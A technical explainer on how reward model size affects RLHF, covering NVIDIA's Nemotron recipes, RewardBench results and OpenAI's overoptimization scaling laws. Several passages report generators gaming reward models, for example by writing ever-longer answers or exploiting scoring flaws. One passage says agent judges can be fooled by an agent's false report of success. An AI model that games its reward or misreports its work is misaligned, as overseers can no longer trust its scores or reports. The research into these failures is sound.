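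Even with a 72B reward model, RLHF often became unstable or collapsed on prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data, so NVIDIA took the RLHF prompts from that same data. The reward model also didn't penalize mixing languages, so for English prompts NVIDIA added a rule that scored any answer containing non-English text 10 points below the lowest score in the batch.

RLHF improved the generators on nearly every benchmark but made them worse at following strict instructions, such as length limits. Wang and colleagues suggested that a large generative reward model might handle such instructions better.

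In the next version, Yang and colleagues used a reward model nearly eight times as large as the generator in total parameters and about seven times as large in active parameters. It receives a conversation and two possible answers, writes out the strengths and weaknesses of each, gives each a helpfulness score and then ranks them. The team took this choice of reward model from the recipe for an earlier NVIDIA model, Nemotron-3-Nano.

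The reward model compared every pair of answers to the same prompt to provide a better training signal. The generator wrote 16 answers per prompt, which makes 120 pairs. With 128 prompts in a batch, each training step required 15,360 comparisons if the reward model judged each pair once. A scalar reward model would have needed only 2,048 passes, without writing any text. The RLHF stage lasted only about 30 steps, so the total was roughly 460,000 comparisons.

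Yang and colleagues report that RLHF with this generative reward model had a negligible effect on instruction-following scores. This fits Wang and colleagues' prediction, but it doesn't show how much the reward model contributed, because Yang's team also put instruction training before RLHF, added a KL penalty and trained only in thinking mode. When they mixed in answers without thinking, instruction following became significantly worse even with the generative reward model.

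### Generators that judge answers

A generator can also do the judging itself. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4, two open-weight models from Chinese developers, do this during training. In *Gemini 2.5*, Google mentions using "the model itself" to help with quality control, but doesn't explain how much of the scoring the model does.

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* offers a related approach, in which earlier versions of the generator act as teachers. After several stages of training, the team chose the version that was best at each type of task. The current generator wrote an answer, and the training program compared the probability that each model gave to every token:

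reward for a token = log(teacher's probability) − log(generator's probability)

A token gets a positive reward if the teacher assigns it a higher probability than the generator does. Each token therefore gets its own feedback, whereas GRPO gives all the tokens in an answer the same feedback. This method needs no scalar head or written verdict, but the teacher has to run alongside the generator.

Yang and colleagues compared this method with RLHF from the same starting point, using ArenaHard v2, a benchmark of open-ended requests. The generator's score on hard prompts rose from 71.5 to 85.5 in 52 steps of training with teachers, while RLHF reached 80.7 after 160 steps. On creative writing, both methods raised the score from 40.6 to about 71.

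The reward model may still have contributed to these results, because one of the three teachers had gone through RLHF and could pass on what it had learned. The method is a fast way to combine skills from several versions of a generator, but some of those versions must first acquire the skills in another way.

Nemotron-Cascade 2 also evaluates its own outputs after training. For difficult olympiad proof problems, the model by default writes 128 proofs, checks each one 64 times and keeps the best 32 for revision. The first round alone takes 8,192 checks, so the method suits a small model better than one that needs a lot of compute.

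### Where automatic checks have replaced the reward model

A program can check several types of answer without a learned scorer. It can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution, run code against a set of tests or count the words in a response. Developers call training with these checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

Automatic checks had a minor role in 2022. Sparrow's training added programmed rewards for valid and concise answers to the scores from its reward models. In NVIDIA's recent systems, they have taken over whole stages of training:

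| Task in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* | What scores the answer |
|---|---|
| Instructions that a program can check | Rules |
| Competitive programming | Test cases |
| Software repairs that the team can run | Compilation and unit tests |
| Other software repairs | GPT-OSS-120B as a judge |
| Questions about long documents | Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 as a judge |
| Open-ended requests | The generative reward model |

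Wang and colleagues removed mathematics and programming prompts from RLHF because they considered learned scores less reliable than automatic checks for these subjects. In an early experiment that kept the mathematics prompts, the generator's result on a 2025 mathematics competition fell by 2%. For competitive programming, Yang and colleagues gave each program either full credit or none, so that the generator could not exploit the scoring to get partial rewards.

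Running tests can also take a lot of computation. Each step of the programming stage in Nemotron-Cascade 2 required 2,048 program runs, which took about seven minutes on 384 processor cores. That is up to 46 core-hours per step, or about 80 seconds of processor time per program. Wang and colleagues describe checking mathematical answers as orders of magnitude faster.

Tests also require an environment where the program can run. Most of the software problems in one stage of Nemotron-Cascade 2 had no such environment, so Yang and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B to evaluate the repairs instead. GPT-OSS-120B has four times as many parameters as the generator.

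Yang and colleagues found that rule-based training on strict instructions could make open-ended answers worse, as measured by ArenaHard. They therefore did this training first and used RLHF later to restore the quality of the answers. NVIDIA's previous system had used the opposite order. In both systems, the reward model scored qualities that no program could check.

Google's closed models use a similar combination. *Gemini 2.5* names "verifiable rewards and model-based generative rewards" as a focus of reinforcement learning, but its account of post-training omits the reward model's size and starting weights. In 2022, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind published both for the systems in the table. The leading closed labs now publish much less, so outsiders cannot tell whether their reward models are smaller than the generator, the same size or larger.

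## Do larger reward models judge better?

When reward models come from the same model family and are trained on the same comparisons, the larger one usually picks the preferred answer more often. The gain is typically one or two percentage points for each doubling in size. Better data or a newer base model can easily outweigh that, and some reward models with under 10 billion parameters now beat older ones with 70 billion. These results are for accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons, which is only part of what makes a reward model useful in training.

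### The first comparisons by size

Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons of short summaries of Reddit posts. Doubling the model's size raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.8 points, and doubling the number of training comparisons raised it by about 1.1. At those rates, doubling the model's size raised accuracy about as much as tripling the labeled data.

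They also gave their 1.3B and 6.7B reward models three tests that differed from the training data:

| Test | 1.3B | 6.7B | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between summaries of news articles | 62.4% | 66.5% | 66.9% |
| Preferring a summary after a labeler made a small improvement | 79.4% | 82.8% | 84.1% |
| Preferring a correct summary to one that swaps who did what | 92.9% | 97.2% | Not reported |

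The 6.7B model is about 2.4 doublings larger, so the rate of 1.8 points per doubling predicts a gain of 4.3 points. The actual gains were 4.1, 3.4 and 4.3. On news articles, the larger model agreed with labelers nearly as often as they agreed with one another. It was still biased towards long summaries. When an improvement made the summary shorter, the 6.7B model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time.

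At the same rate, InstructGPT's reward model would gain almost 9 percentage points of accuracy if it had 175B parameters instead of 6B. That estimate is probably too high, because InstructGPT covered many more tasks and the gains have to shrink as accuracy approaches the limit set by disagreement among labelers.

Meta ran a similar comparison with far more data. Its annotators wrote a prompt and chose between answers from two versions of the chat model, and Meta held back 1,000 comparisons from each weekly batch for testing. The team trained reward models of several sizes as the dataset grew. *Llama 2* shows that larger models were more accurate at similar amounts of data, and that accuracy was still rising when the dataset reached its final size of about 1.4 million comparisons.

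Both teams tested reward models on their own labelers' choices. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, the first public benchmark for comparing reward models from different developers. It has 2,985 prompts, each with two answers, one of them better for a verifiable reason. For example, one program works and the other has a bug, or one answer addresses the question and the other addresses a slightly different one. The overall score also includes several older preference test sets, at half weight.

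Lambert and colleagues compared two families of chat models at three sizes. They scored answers with the DPO formula, so none of these models had a scalar head.

| RewardBench score | 7B | 13B or 14B | 70B or 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2 | 71.7 | 73.4 | 76.1 |
| Qwen1.5-Chat | 68.7 | 69.8 | 68.2 |

Tülu 2 gained about 1.3 points per doubling in size. Qwen's average hardly moved from 7B to 72B, but its accuracy on ordinary chat rose from 53.6% to 62.3%, while its accuracy on reasoning fell from 90.4% to 85.5%. Lambert and colleagues suspected that the Qwen models generalized poorly to text unlike their training data. In the same ranking, an 8B reward model built on the newer Llama 3 scored 89.0, almost 13 points more than the largest Tülu model.

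### How small reward models caught up

The clearest evidence for small reward models comes from Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They trained eight scalar reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, using the ordinary pairwise loss. Their main change was to collect 40 million comparisons from public sources and train on the best 26 million.

The table compares four of these models with older ones. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is harder than the original benchmark because the reward model usually has to pick the one right answer from four, so random guessing scores 25% instead of 50%.

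| Reward model | Size | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 | 0.6B | 85.2 | 61.3 | 70.9 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 | 1.7B | 90.3 | 68.3 | 75.2 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 | 4B | 93.4 | 75.5 | 77.8 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 | 8B | 93.7 | 78.2 | 79.3 |
| Older Skywork, Llama 3.1 | 8B | 93.1 | 71.8 | 69.1 |
| Older Skywork, Gemma 2 | 27B | 94.3 | 75.3 | 71.2 |
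| INF-ORM, Llama 3.1 | 70B | 95.1 | 76.5 | 73.8 |

On the seven-test average, the 0.6B model almost matches a 27B model from the same developer's previous series, and the 1.7B model beats the 70B model.

To build the dataset, people first checked a small set of comparisons under strict rules, which required them to use a search engine for factual claims and have code tested. Several strong language models then labeled similar comparisons, with human-checked examples in their prompts. The team trained a reward model on the result and tested it on the human-checked comparisons. For the next round, the team collected eight similar comparisons for each one the model got wrong and fewer for each one it got right, depending on the model's confidence. For a correct prediction made with 70% confidence, they collected three.

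Eight rounds produced about a million comparisons. A second, automated stage then went through tens of millions more. It kept any comparison whose existing label matched a confident prediction from the best reward model, and it used language models to check others.

Two Skywork models built on Llama 3.1 8B show roughly how much this helped. The older one scored 71.8 on RewardBench 2, while the new one scored 84.1 in Malik and colleagues' tests. That was the highest score in their comparison, ahead of every 70B reward model and of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large commercial model that scored 79.5 when prompted as a judge.

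Larger models still scored higher when trained on the same data. On the seven-test average, the Qwen3 models gained about 2.9 points per doubling in size between 0.6B and 1.7B, and 1.5 points between 4B and 8B. Part of the small models' accuracy also comes from larger models, because strong language models did much of the labeling. A developer needs those larger models only to build the dataset, not each time the reward model scores an answer.

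#### Reading in both directions

*Tiny Reward Models* (Pan, 2025) used much smaller networks of a different type, built from ModernBERT, an encoder in which each token has access to the text both before and after it. Encoders learn by filling in hidden words, so Pan framed judging as a fill-in-the-blank task. The model reads an instruction, two answers labeled 0 and 1, and a final sentence with the number of the better answer missing. Pan also tried a standard classification layer on the encoder, but it worked less well.

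| RewardBench accuracy | Chat | Reasoning | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three 400M specialists, one for each category | 78.8% | 91.2% | 89.3% | 86.4% |
| One 400M model for all categories | 71.0% | 76.7% | 79.2% | 75.6% |
| Llama3-SteerLM-RM, 70B | 89.7% | 90.6% | 92.8% | 91.0% |

The specialists rival a model 175 times their size on reasoning and come close on safety, but are 11 points behind on chat. Pan suggests the larger model does better on chat because its base model had already been trained on conversations. An extra round of training on conversations raised the chat specialist's score to 83.9%.

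This comparison is not quite fair, because Pan's models see both answers at once, while a scalar reward model scores each answer separately. The best results also require a separate model for each category. A single 400M model scored almost 11 points lower overall, and even three 150M specialists scored higher than that, at 78.4%.

It isn't clear how much reading in both directions contributed. Pan combined the fill-in-the-blank format with freezing the lower layers and restricting changes to the weights, and did not test each ingredient separately. An older 400M encoder from the OpenAssistant project, which also reads in both directions, scored 38.5% on reasoning, which is worse than guessing.

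#### Working backwards from the answer

A third approach needs no preference data or training at all. Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026), in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, show a small language model only the answer and ask it to guess the instruction that produced it. The score is the word overlap between the guess and the real instruction, measured by F1:

F1 = 2 × number of shared words / total number of words in both instructions

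Suppose the real instruction is "Name three causes of the French Revolution". From a good answer, the model might predict "List three causes of the French Revolution". The two instructions share six words and have 14 in total. The score is twice the number of shared words divided by the total, so it is 12/14, or 0.86. From an off-topic answer, the model might predict "Explain the main effects of the Russian Revolution", which shares only three words with the real instruction. The total is now 15, so the score is 6/15, or 0.4.

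Wang, Brahman and colleagues tested this method, called FLIP, with 13 language models of up to 8B parameters on four of RewardBench 2's six categories. They left out safety, where the right answer is often a refusal, and a category with one-word answers. FLIP averaged 34.5%, while the same models scored between 17.3% and 21.0%, depending on the prompt, when asked to judge directly. FLIP's advantage was largest for the smallest models, which the team attributes to small models being better at producing plausible text than at evaluating it.

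But almost all of FLIP's success came from one category, recognizing answers that stay on topic, where it scored 59.6%. It scored only 27.9% on factual accuracy and 27.2% on mathematics, barely above the 25% expected by chance. This makes sense because an answer that lists three false causes of the French Revolution leads to the same guess about the question as one that lists three true causes.

Training on good comparisons, where they are available, helps far more. With an untrained Qwen3 8B model, FLIP averaged 39.7% on these four categories. Skywork's reward model, also built on Qwen3 8B, averaged 75.8%.

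### Judging computer-use tasks

Small models have more trouble when they judge something long and complicated. A computer-use agent is a model that operates websites and apps by clicking and typing, and one attempt at a task can take 100 steps. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,019 such attempts for *OSReward*, a benchmark that covers the web, Android, Windows and Ubuntu. Three people independently decided whether each attempt had succeeded, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements.

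The team then asked 27 models that read both text and images for the same verdict. Each model received the last five screenshots and a written record of the agent's thoughts and actions. Only the most capable commercial models came close to 90% accuracy, which Sun and colleagues call a common minimum for use in training. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 89.7%, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 89.5%. The weakest model, Qwen3-VL-30B, scored 69.4%. A judge that called every attempt a failure would have scored 57%.

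The judges' most common mistake was accepting an unfinished task as complete. Removing the written record reduced accuracy by 7.2 points on average, while changing the number of screenshots made little difference. The judges seem to rely heavily on the agent's own account, so a false report of success can produce a wrong verdict. On 284 especially difficult attempts, even Claude Opus 4.8 was right only 69.7% of the time, no better than answering "failure" every time.

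These results show that judging computer use takes a very capable model, but not how large it has to be, because the commercial developers haven't published their models' sizes. Among open models, the generation can matter more than the size. The newer Qwen3.5-9B scored 76.7%, higher than the much larger Qwen3-VL-235B, which scored 74.0%.

Specialized training narrowed the gap here too. Sun and colleagues trained two Qwen3.5 models on almost 100,000 examples, keeping only attempts on which several strong judges agreed:

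| Judge | All attempts, before training | All attempts, after | Difficult attempts, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 76.7% | 86.1% | 60.2% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 82.2% | 85.6% | 62.7% |

Sun and colleagues concluded that extra size adds little once a model has had this training. Their comparison is a weak test of that conclusion, because the larger model uses a mixture of experts with only about 3 billion active parameters. It has almost four times as many parameters in total as the 9B model but does less computation per token.

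The trained 9B model is still about 10 points behind Claude Opus 4.8 on the difficult attempts, but it is much cheaper. The team estimates that a modest reinforcement learning run needs 51,200 verdicts, which would cost about $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $68 with the 9B model.

### Why size helps more with some questions

Malik and colleagues trained reward models on both the 8B and the 70B version of Llama 3.1 Instruct, which makes it possible to see where the extra parameters help:

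| RewardBench 2 category | Prompts | 8B | 70B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 475 | 74.3 | 81.3 | +7.0 |
| Mathematics | 183 | 61.7 | 69.9 | +8.2 |
| Several equally good answers | 102 | 76.4 | 88.3 | +11.9 |
| Exact instructions | 160 | 44.4 | 41.9 | −2.5 |
| Safety | 450 | 89.6 | 88.4 | −1.2 |
| Staying on topic | 495 | 90.7 | 86.5 | −4.2 |
| Average of the categories | | 72.8 | 76.1 | +3.3 |

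Some of these differences are small (2.5 points on exact instructions is four prompts), but the pattern is plausible. A reward model can't reject a wrong date unless it has stored the right one or can work it out, and larger models store more facts. The category with several good answers includes questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model has to identify all the right answers, give them similar scores and score every wrong answer lower.

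Noticing that an answer is rude or off topic takes much less knowledge, because the evidence is in the text. The 8B model was already good at judging whether answers stayed on topic, so a larger one had little room to improve. Checking a proof is harder, because each step has to follow from earlier ones and a single mistake can invalidate an argument that reads well.

Pan's results seem to contradict this, because the 400M specialists did best on reasoning and worst on chat. The way RewardBench tests reasoning may explain it. In the mathematics pairs, a person wrote the correct answer and a language model wrote the wrong one, so a reward model could partly rely on style. The two programs in a coding pair often differ by only a token or two, and Pan's models could compare them side by side. Both tasks are probably easier than finding a mistake in a single unfamiliar proof.

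#### Noisy labels hide differences

As well as capping accuracy, disagreement among labelers makes a good reward model look more like a mediocre one. Suppose a share *q* of the labels in a test set are effectively coin flips. A reward model that is right on a fraction *a* of the other comparisons will have a measured accuracy of

(1 − q) × a + q / 2

If 40% of the labels are random, a reward model that is right on 90% of the clear comparisons scores 74% overall, and one that is right on 80% scores 68%, so the gap between them shrinks from 10 points to 6.

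A larger reward model has little room to show an advantage on test data with unclear labels. Meta's helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators 80.7% of the time when they had called one answer "significantly better", but only 54.7% of the time when they saw a negligible difference or were unsure. Lambert and colleagues put the accuracy ceiling for several older public test sets between 60% and 70%.

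Skywork's models fit this pattern. From the 0.6B model to the 8B model, accuracy rose by 16.9 points on RewardBench 2, where most of the right answers were verified. It rose by only 5.3 points on a test of ordinary human preferences, the smallest gain on any of the seven tests.

### Saturated and contaminated tests

RewardBench no longer separates strong reward models well. Skywork's results table includes models from 4B to 70B that all score between 93 and 96 on RewardBench, but their averages on the seven tests range from 69.1 to 79.3. Liu and colleagues found that raising a RewardBench score from about 80 to over 90 did not reliably improve results on other tests. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse results after RLHF.

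Liu and colleagues report that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or very similar training data. Because these models are not independent, an apparent effect of size in such a ranking may come from the base models or training data they share.

Test questions or close copies of them may also have ended up in the training data, a problem called contamination. RewardBench took many of its prompts from public benchmarks, and developers build training sets from public data too. For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues used unreleased questions from real users for about 70% of the prompts and checked for overlap with 20 common benchmarks.

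Leading models score about 20 points lower on the new test, but contamination of the old one isn't the only possible reason. Choosing among four answers is harder than choosing between two. A reward model that wins 95.1% of its pairs, as the 70B INF-ORM model did on RewardBench, would beat three wrong answers about 86% of the time if its mistakes were independent:

0.951 × 0.951 × 0.951 ≈ 0.86

INF-ORM actually scored 76.5 on RewardBench 2. The remaining gap of almost 10 points could come from harder questions, contamination of the old test, or both.

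## Does a larger reward model train a better generator?

A larger reward model usually trains a better generator, but the gain is modest. In experiments that change only the reward model's size, the larger one tends to train a generator that scores one to four points higher on reasoning tests. The gain shrinks as reward models grow, and a smaller reward model has sometimes trained a better generator for open-ended chat. The larger reward model also uses more compute, so these experiments don't show whether it is the best use of that compute.

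### How far can a generator train before it gets worse?

The most precise measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI studied how overoptimization depends on the size of the reward model. They used InstructGPT's 6B reward model as the gold evaluator, scoring 100,000 pairs of answers with it and labeling the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They then trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for testing.

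They then trained a 1.2B generator against each reward model, using PPO without a KL penalty, and tracked the gold evaluator's score during training. They also tried best-of-*n* sampling, with up to 60,000 answers per prompt.

The gold score rose at first and later fell. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A 12M reward model picked "A sponge" when choosing from 10 answers, but an answer about a tornado when choosing from 100. It scored the tornado answer at 0.90 and the sponge answer at 0.23, while the gold evaluator scored them at −0.34 and 0.48, respectively.

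Single prompts are erratic, but the averages over many prompts follow simple curves. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained generator and the one it started from, whose average gold score counts as 0. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit well:

best-of-*n*: gold reward = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (a − b × log d)

The coefficient *a* describes the early improvement, and *b* describes how strongly the curve bends down afterwards. The second formula can't hold very close to the start, because its slope there is infinite.

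The team chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and the formula then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. This extrapolation is smaller than the answer counts suggest. The KL divergence of best-of-*n* sampling is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so 60 times as many answers raises its square root, *d*, only from 2.4 to 3.2.

To find the best point to stop reinforcement learning, we can take the slope of the second formula and set it to zero:

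a − b × log d − b = 0

This gives log d = a/b − 1, so the peak is at

d = e^(a/b − 1)

At that distance the part in brackets, a − b × log d, equals b, so the gold reward at the peak is b × d.

Here is what happens if *a* is 1 and *b* falls from 0.5 to 0.4. (These values are only an illustration.)

| | b = 0.5 | b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| *d* at the peak | 2.72 | 4.48 |
| KL divergence at the peak | 7.4 | 20.1 |
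| Gold reward at the peak | 1.36 | 1.79 |
| KL divergence at which the gold reward is back to 0 | 54.6 | 148.4 |

Reducing *b* by a fifth raises the peak by almost a third and lets the generator move nearly three times as far in KL divergence before it starts to get worse.

In the reinforcement learning runs, Gao and colleagues could use the same *a* for every reward model, while *b* fell smoothly as the reward models grew. The decline was roughly logarithmic, so each doubling in size lowered *b* by about the same amount.

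The advantage of a larger reward model therefore appears late in training. In the example, both curves give a gold reward of 1 when *d* is 1. When *d* reaches 2.72, the first curve peaks at 1.36, while the second is at 1.63 and still rising. A team that stops training early or keeps the generator close to the reference model should see little benefit from a larger reward model.

In best-of-*n* sampling, *a* changes with the reward model's size as well. The peak is at d = a/(2b), where the gold reward is a²/(4b). (A caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum reward, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

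#### Why the curve bends

Gao and colleagues link the two coefficients to two kinds of error. A reward model's scores contain some noise, so choosing high-scoring answers partly selects for noise. If the noise and true quality are normally distributed with equal variance, only half of any increase in the score reflects better quality. This kind of noise slows improvement in the gold score, which lowers *a*, but it can't make the gold score fall.

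The fall probably happens because the generator writes answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model may learn to reward length. The generator can then write answers far longer than any labeler saw, even though the extra length no longer improves them. If this explanation is right, a lower *b* means the reward model scores unfamiliar answers more accurately.

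#### More data and fresh data

More comparison data can improve a reward model, as can a larger network. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than chance, and the larger ones didn't need noticeably less data to get past this point. After that, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. The added comparisons had to be new. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons left the validation loss at 0.684, close to the 0.693 of random guessing, while training on 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655.

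Gao and colleagues also suspected that two reward models with the same validation loss would be equally hard to exploit, regardless of their size and amount of training data, but they found only weak evidence for this. If it is true, a team could collect more comparisons instead of training a larger reward model.

Another possibility is to collect comparisons on the generator's latest answers and retrain the reward model during the run. If each of *k* reward models covers an equal part of the distance, the formula becomes

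gold reward = d × (a − b × log d + b × log k)

The peak is then *k* times as far away and *k* times as high, so a single retraining would double its height. That is far more than the example gained from a lower *b*, but the estimate is surely too optimistic. The formula assumes that *a* and *b* stay the same after each retraining and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues expected it to break down when the steps become too short.

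#### What the gold evaluator leaves out

The gold evaluator ranks a given pair of answers the same way every time, while people disagree on about a quarter of pairs. It also has the same GPT-3 architecture as the reward models, so they may make some of the same mistakes. Some of its scores are questionable too. Of 30,000 answers to the riddle, the reward model scored one about a pothole highest, and the gold evaluator scored that answer slightly above the sponge answer.

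The largest reward model was also only half the size of the gold evaluator. The experiment covers reward models from 1/400 to 2.5 times the generator's size, but we can't infer from it whether a 175B reward model would have learned more than a 6B one from human comparisons.

### Does a larger generator need a larger reward model?

Gao and colleagues trained a 6B generator and a 1.2B generator against the same 12M reward model, and the larger one did not exploit the reward model's weaknesses much faster. The 6B generator started with a higher gold score and gained less, but both gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between the reward model's score and the gold score was also almost the same for both generators. A 3B reward model gave similar results.

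So it made little difference whether the generator was 100 or 500 times as large as the reward model. This supports OpenAI's choice of a single 6B reward model for all three sizes of InstructGPT, though results from two generator sizes are limited evidence.

Hou and colleagues also found that larger generators gained less from RLHF, across a wider range of sizes. With a 32B reward model, RLHF improved a 9B generator by 4.4 points on reasoning tests and a 200B generator by only 1.9. The team called this inverse scaling. The pattern persisted with a 200B reward model, so it doesn't seem to be simply because the reward model was too small for the generator. A larger generator starts out better and has less to gain.

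*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports less reassuring results. Its generators, from 0.6B to 8B, all trained against the same judge, a language model that reasons before giving its verdict. The 8B generator reached the highest peak quality but began to decline after about 130 steps. The 4B generator peaked at around step 320, and the two smallest peaked near the end of the run. When the judge gave its verdict without reasoning, larger generators simply scored higher.

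These peaks are measured in training steps and Gao's in KL divergence, so both results could be right if larger generators moved away from their starting point faster in the newer runs. But in Gao's runs, the 6B generator had moved less than the 1.2B one after the same number of steps. The newer paper doesn't identify the cause. A team with a larger generator may have to stop training earlier, even if it doesn't need a larger reward model.

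### Reward models of 9B and 32B

Gao trained generators to score well with a reward model, and a gold evaluator's scores can't show whether the generators became better at anything useful. Hou and colleagues used ordinary benchmarks instead. They trained a 9B and a 32B reward model on the same data with nearly the same training settings, then trained the same 9B generator against each.

The table gives the average over four tests of mathematics, science and programming. Before reinforcement learning, the generator averaged 45.6.

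| Training method | 9B reward model | 32B reward model |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, 4 answers per prompt | 47.6 | 49.2 |
| GRPO, 4 answers per prompt | 47.4 | 49.1 |
| PPO, 16 answers per prompt | 48.5 | 49.6 |
| GRPO, 16 answers per prompt | 48.3 | 49.5 |

The 32B reward model was better in every row, by 1.1 to 1.7 points. That is a large difference relative to the total gain from RLHF. With four answers per prompt, RLHF added about 2 points using the 9B reward model and about 3.6 using the 32B one.

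We can also use this table to compare two ways of spending compute. By the operation counts used for InstructGPT, a 9B generator and its reference model need 90 billion operations per answer token under GRPO. A 9B reward model adds 18 billion and a 32B one adds 64 billion. If all answers have the same length, the totals for one token position across a prompt's answers are:

- 4 answers with the 32B reward model: 4 × 154 = 616 billion operations, for an average of 49.1
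- 16 answers with the 9B reward model: 16 × 108 = 1,728 billion operations, for an average of 48.3

The larger reward model gave a better result with little more than a third of the compute. The gap of 0.8 points could be partly chance, and the comparison excludes the compute used to train the reward models, but in this experiment the extra parameters were a better use of compute than the extra answers.

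Hou and colleagues also measured general preferences with AlignBench, a test of open-ended requests in Chinese, after removing its mathematics and reasoning questions. On this test, however, the generator trained with the 9B reward model clearly outperformed the one trained with the 32B reward model. The researchers suggest that the 32B reward model overfitted noise in the preference data.

I think the labels are a large part of the story here, because the two kinds of training data were so different.

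For mathematics and code, the reward models learned from labels that marked each answer correct or incorrect. For chat, about 40% of the data, they learned from preferences, which are less reliable labels because reasonable people disagree. A larger network can learn more from reliable labels but also memorize more unreliable ones.

Better reward models also helped less in training than in picking answers. When Hou and colleagues used the reward models for best-of-*n* sampling, scores on the reasoning tests rose considerably more than after PPO with the same number of answers per prompt.

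Two other experiments fit this split between reasoning and chat. *ReasonFlux-PRM* (2025) compares 1.5B and 7B process reward models, each used to train two 7B generators with GRPO. The larger one added 3.0 to 3.8 points on math and science tests. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compares 13B and 70B reward models in PPO on more general data. The larger reward models were better at judging responses, but improving the reward model raised the generator's overall results surprisingly little. Malik and colleagues similarly found that PPO worked about equally well with reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2.

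### Reward models of 7B to 72B

NVIDIA chose its 72B reward model for Nemotron-Cascade after comparing four sizes. Wang and colleagues trained 7B, 14B, 32B and 72B reward models from the Qwen2.5-Instruct series on 82,000 comparisons. The models' RewardBench scores rose from 92.0 for the smallest to 95.2 for the largest. The team then used each reward model to train AceReason-Nemotron-1.0-7B, an earlier NVIDIA reasoning model, with the same RLHF recipe.

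ArenaHard measured the generators' chat quality by having a language model compare answers to difficult user requests. Such judges tend to favor long and heavily formatted answers, so ArenaHard also has a style-controlled score that adjusts for these features. The generator trained with the 72B reward model had the best style-controlled score.

The 7B reward model looked much better without style control than with it. The training curves show that this was because the generator raised its reward by writing longer and longer answers. With the 72B reward model, answer length stayed much more stable.

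The generator trained with the 72B reward model also scored about 3% higher on AIME25, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, so it solved about one more problem on average. On programming tests, the size of the reward model changed the results by less than 1%.

The generator improved at mathematics even though NVIDIA had removed mathematics prompts from RLHF. Wang and colleagues found that RLHF made the generator less wordy and repetitive, which leaves more of its token limit for useful reasoning. A reward model that favors length would weaken this effect.

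#### Keeping the 7B run stable

Training against the 7B reward model tended to collapse early. Wang and colleagues tried three remedies:

- A small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.001, to keep the generator closer to its starting point.
- Equal weight for every answer instead of every token. If every token counts equally, an answer of 2,000 tokens has ten times the influence of one with 200, which can encourage length to run away.
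- Bounded rewards. The training program standardizes the scores within each group of answers and squeezes them into the range from −1 to 1 with the tanh function. An answer one standard deviation above the average gets 0.76, and one three standard deviations above gets 0.995, so a single extreme score can't dominate an update.

The table shows the best checkpoint from each run before it collapsed. All three runs used the KL penalty.

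| Run with the 7B reward model | Step | ArenaHard | With style control | AIME25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for every token | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 | 52.6 |
| Equal weight for every answer | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 | 53.2 |
| Equal weight for every answer, bounded rewards | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 | 51.2 |

The remedies let training run almost three times as long, and the ordinary ArenaHard score kept rising. But the longest run scored lower than the second run on style-controlled ArenaHard and had the lowest AIME25 score of the three. The gap between the ordinary and style-controlled ArenaHard scores also grew from 2.1 points to 5.0. Much of the generator's gain in the longest run seems to have been in style.

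With the 72B reward model, the three remedies made little difference. A run with all of them scored 89.1 on style-controlled ArenaHard and 73.8 on AIME25, while a run with none scored 89.4 and 75.0. Wang and colleagues concluded that the larger model's scores were accurate and consistent enough without the remedies.

That conclusion may overstate the reward model's effect. The runs with the 72B reward model used a different generator, NVIDIA's 8B model after supervised fine-tuning, which scored 70.0 on ArenaHard before RLHF. The stronger starting point could explain some of the stability. It also means the scores near 90 can't be compared with the scores near 50 in the table.

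### When the judge has a worked solution

A reward model may not need to be so large if it has a reference solution to compare against. In *DRT*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8B generator to answer questions about images, videos and text with very short reasoning. For each training problem, GPT-5.1 had already written and checked a step-by-step solution. A language model judge compared the generator's reasoning with this solution and counted the matching steps.

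A correct final answer earned 0.9. A wrong one could still earn partial credit:

partial credit = 0.8 × share of the solution's steps that match × (1 − 0.5 × share of those matches that rest on invented facts)

If the generator reproduces four of eight steps and one of the four relies on an invented measurement, it gets 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.875 = 0.35. The full reward also included smaller amounts for the right format and for useful extra steps.

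Xu and colleagues repeated the training with five Qwen3 judges and kept everything else the same. Active parameters for the mixture-of-experts models are in brackets.

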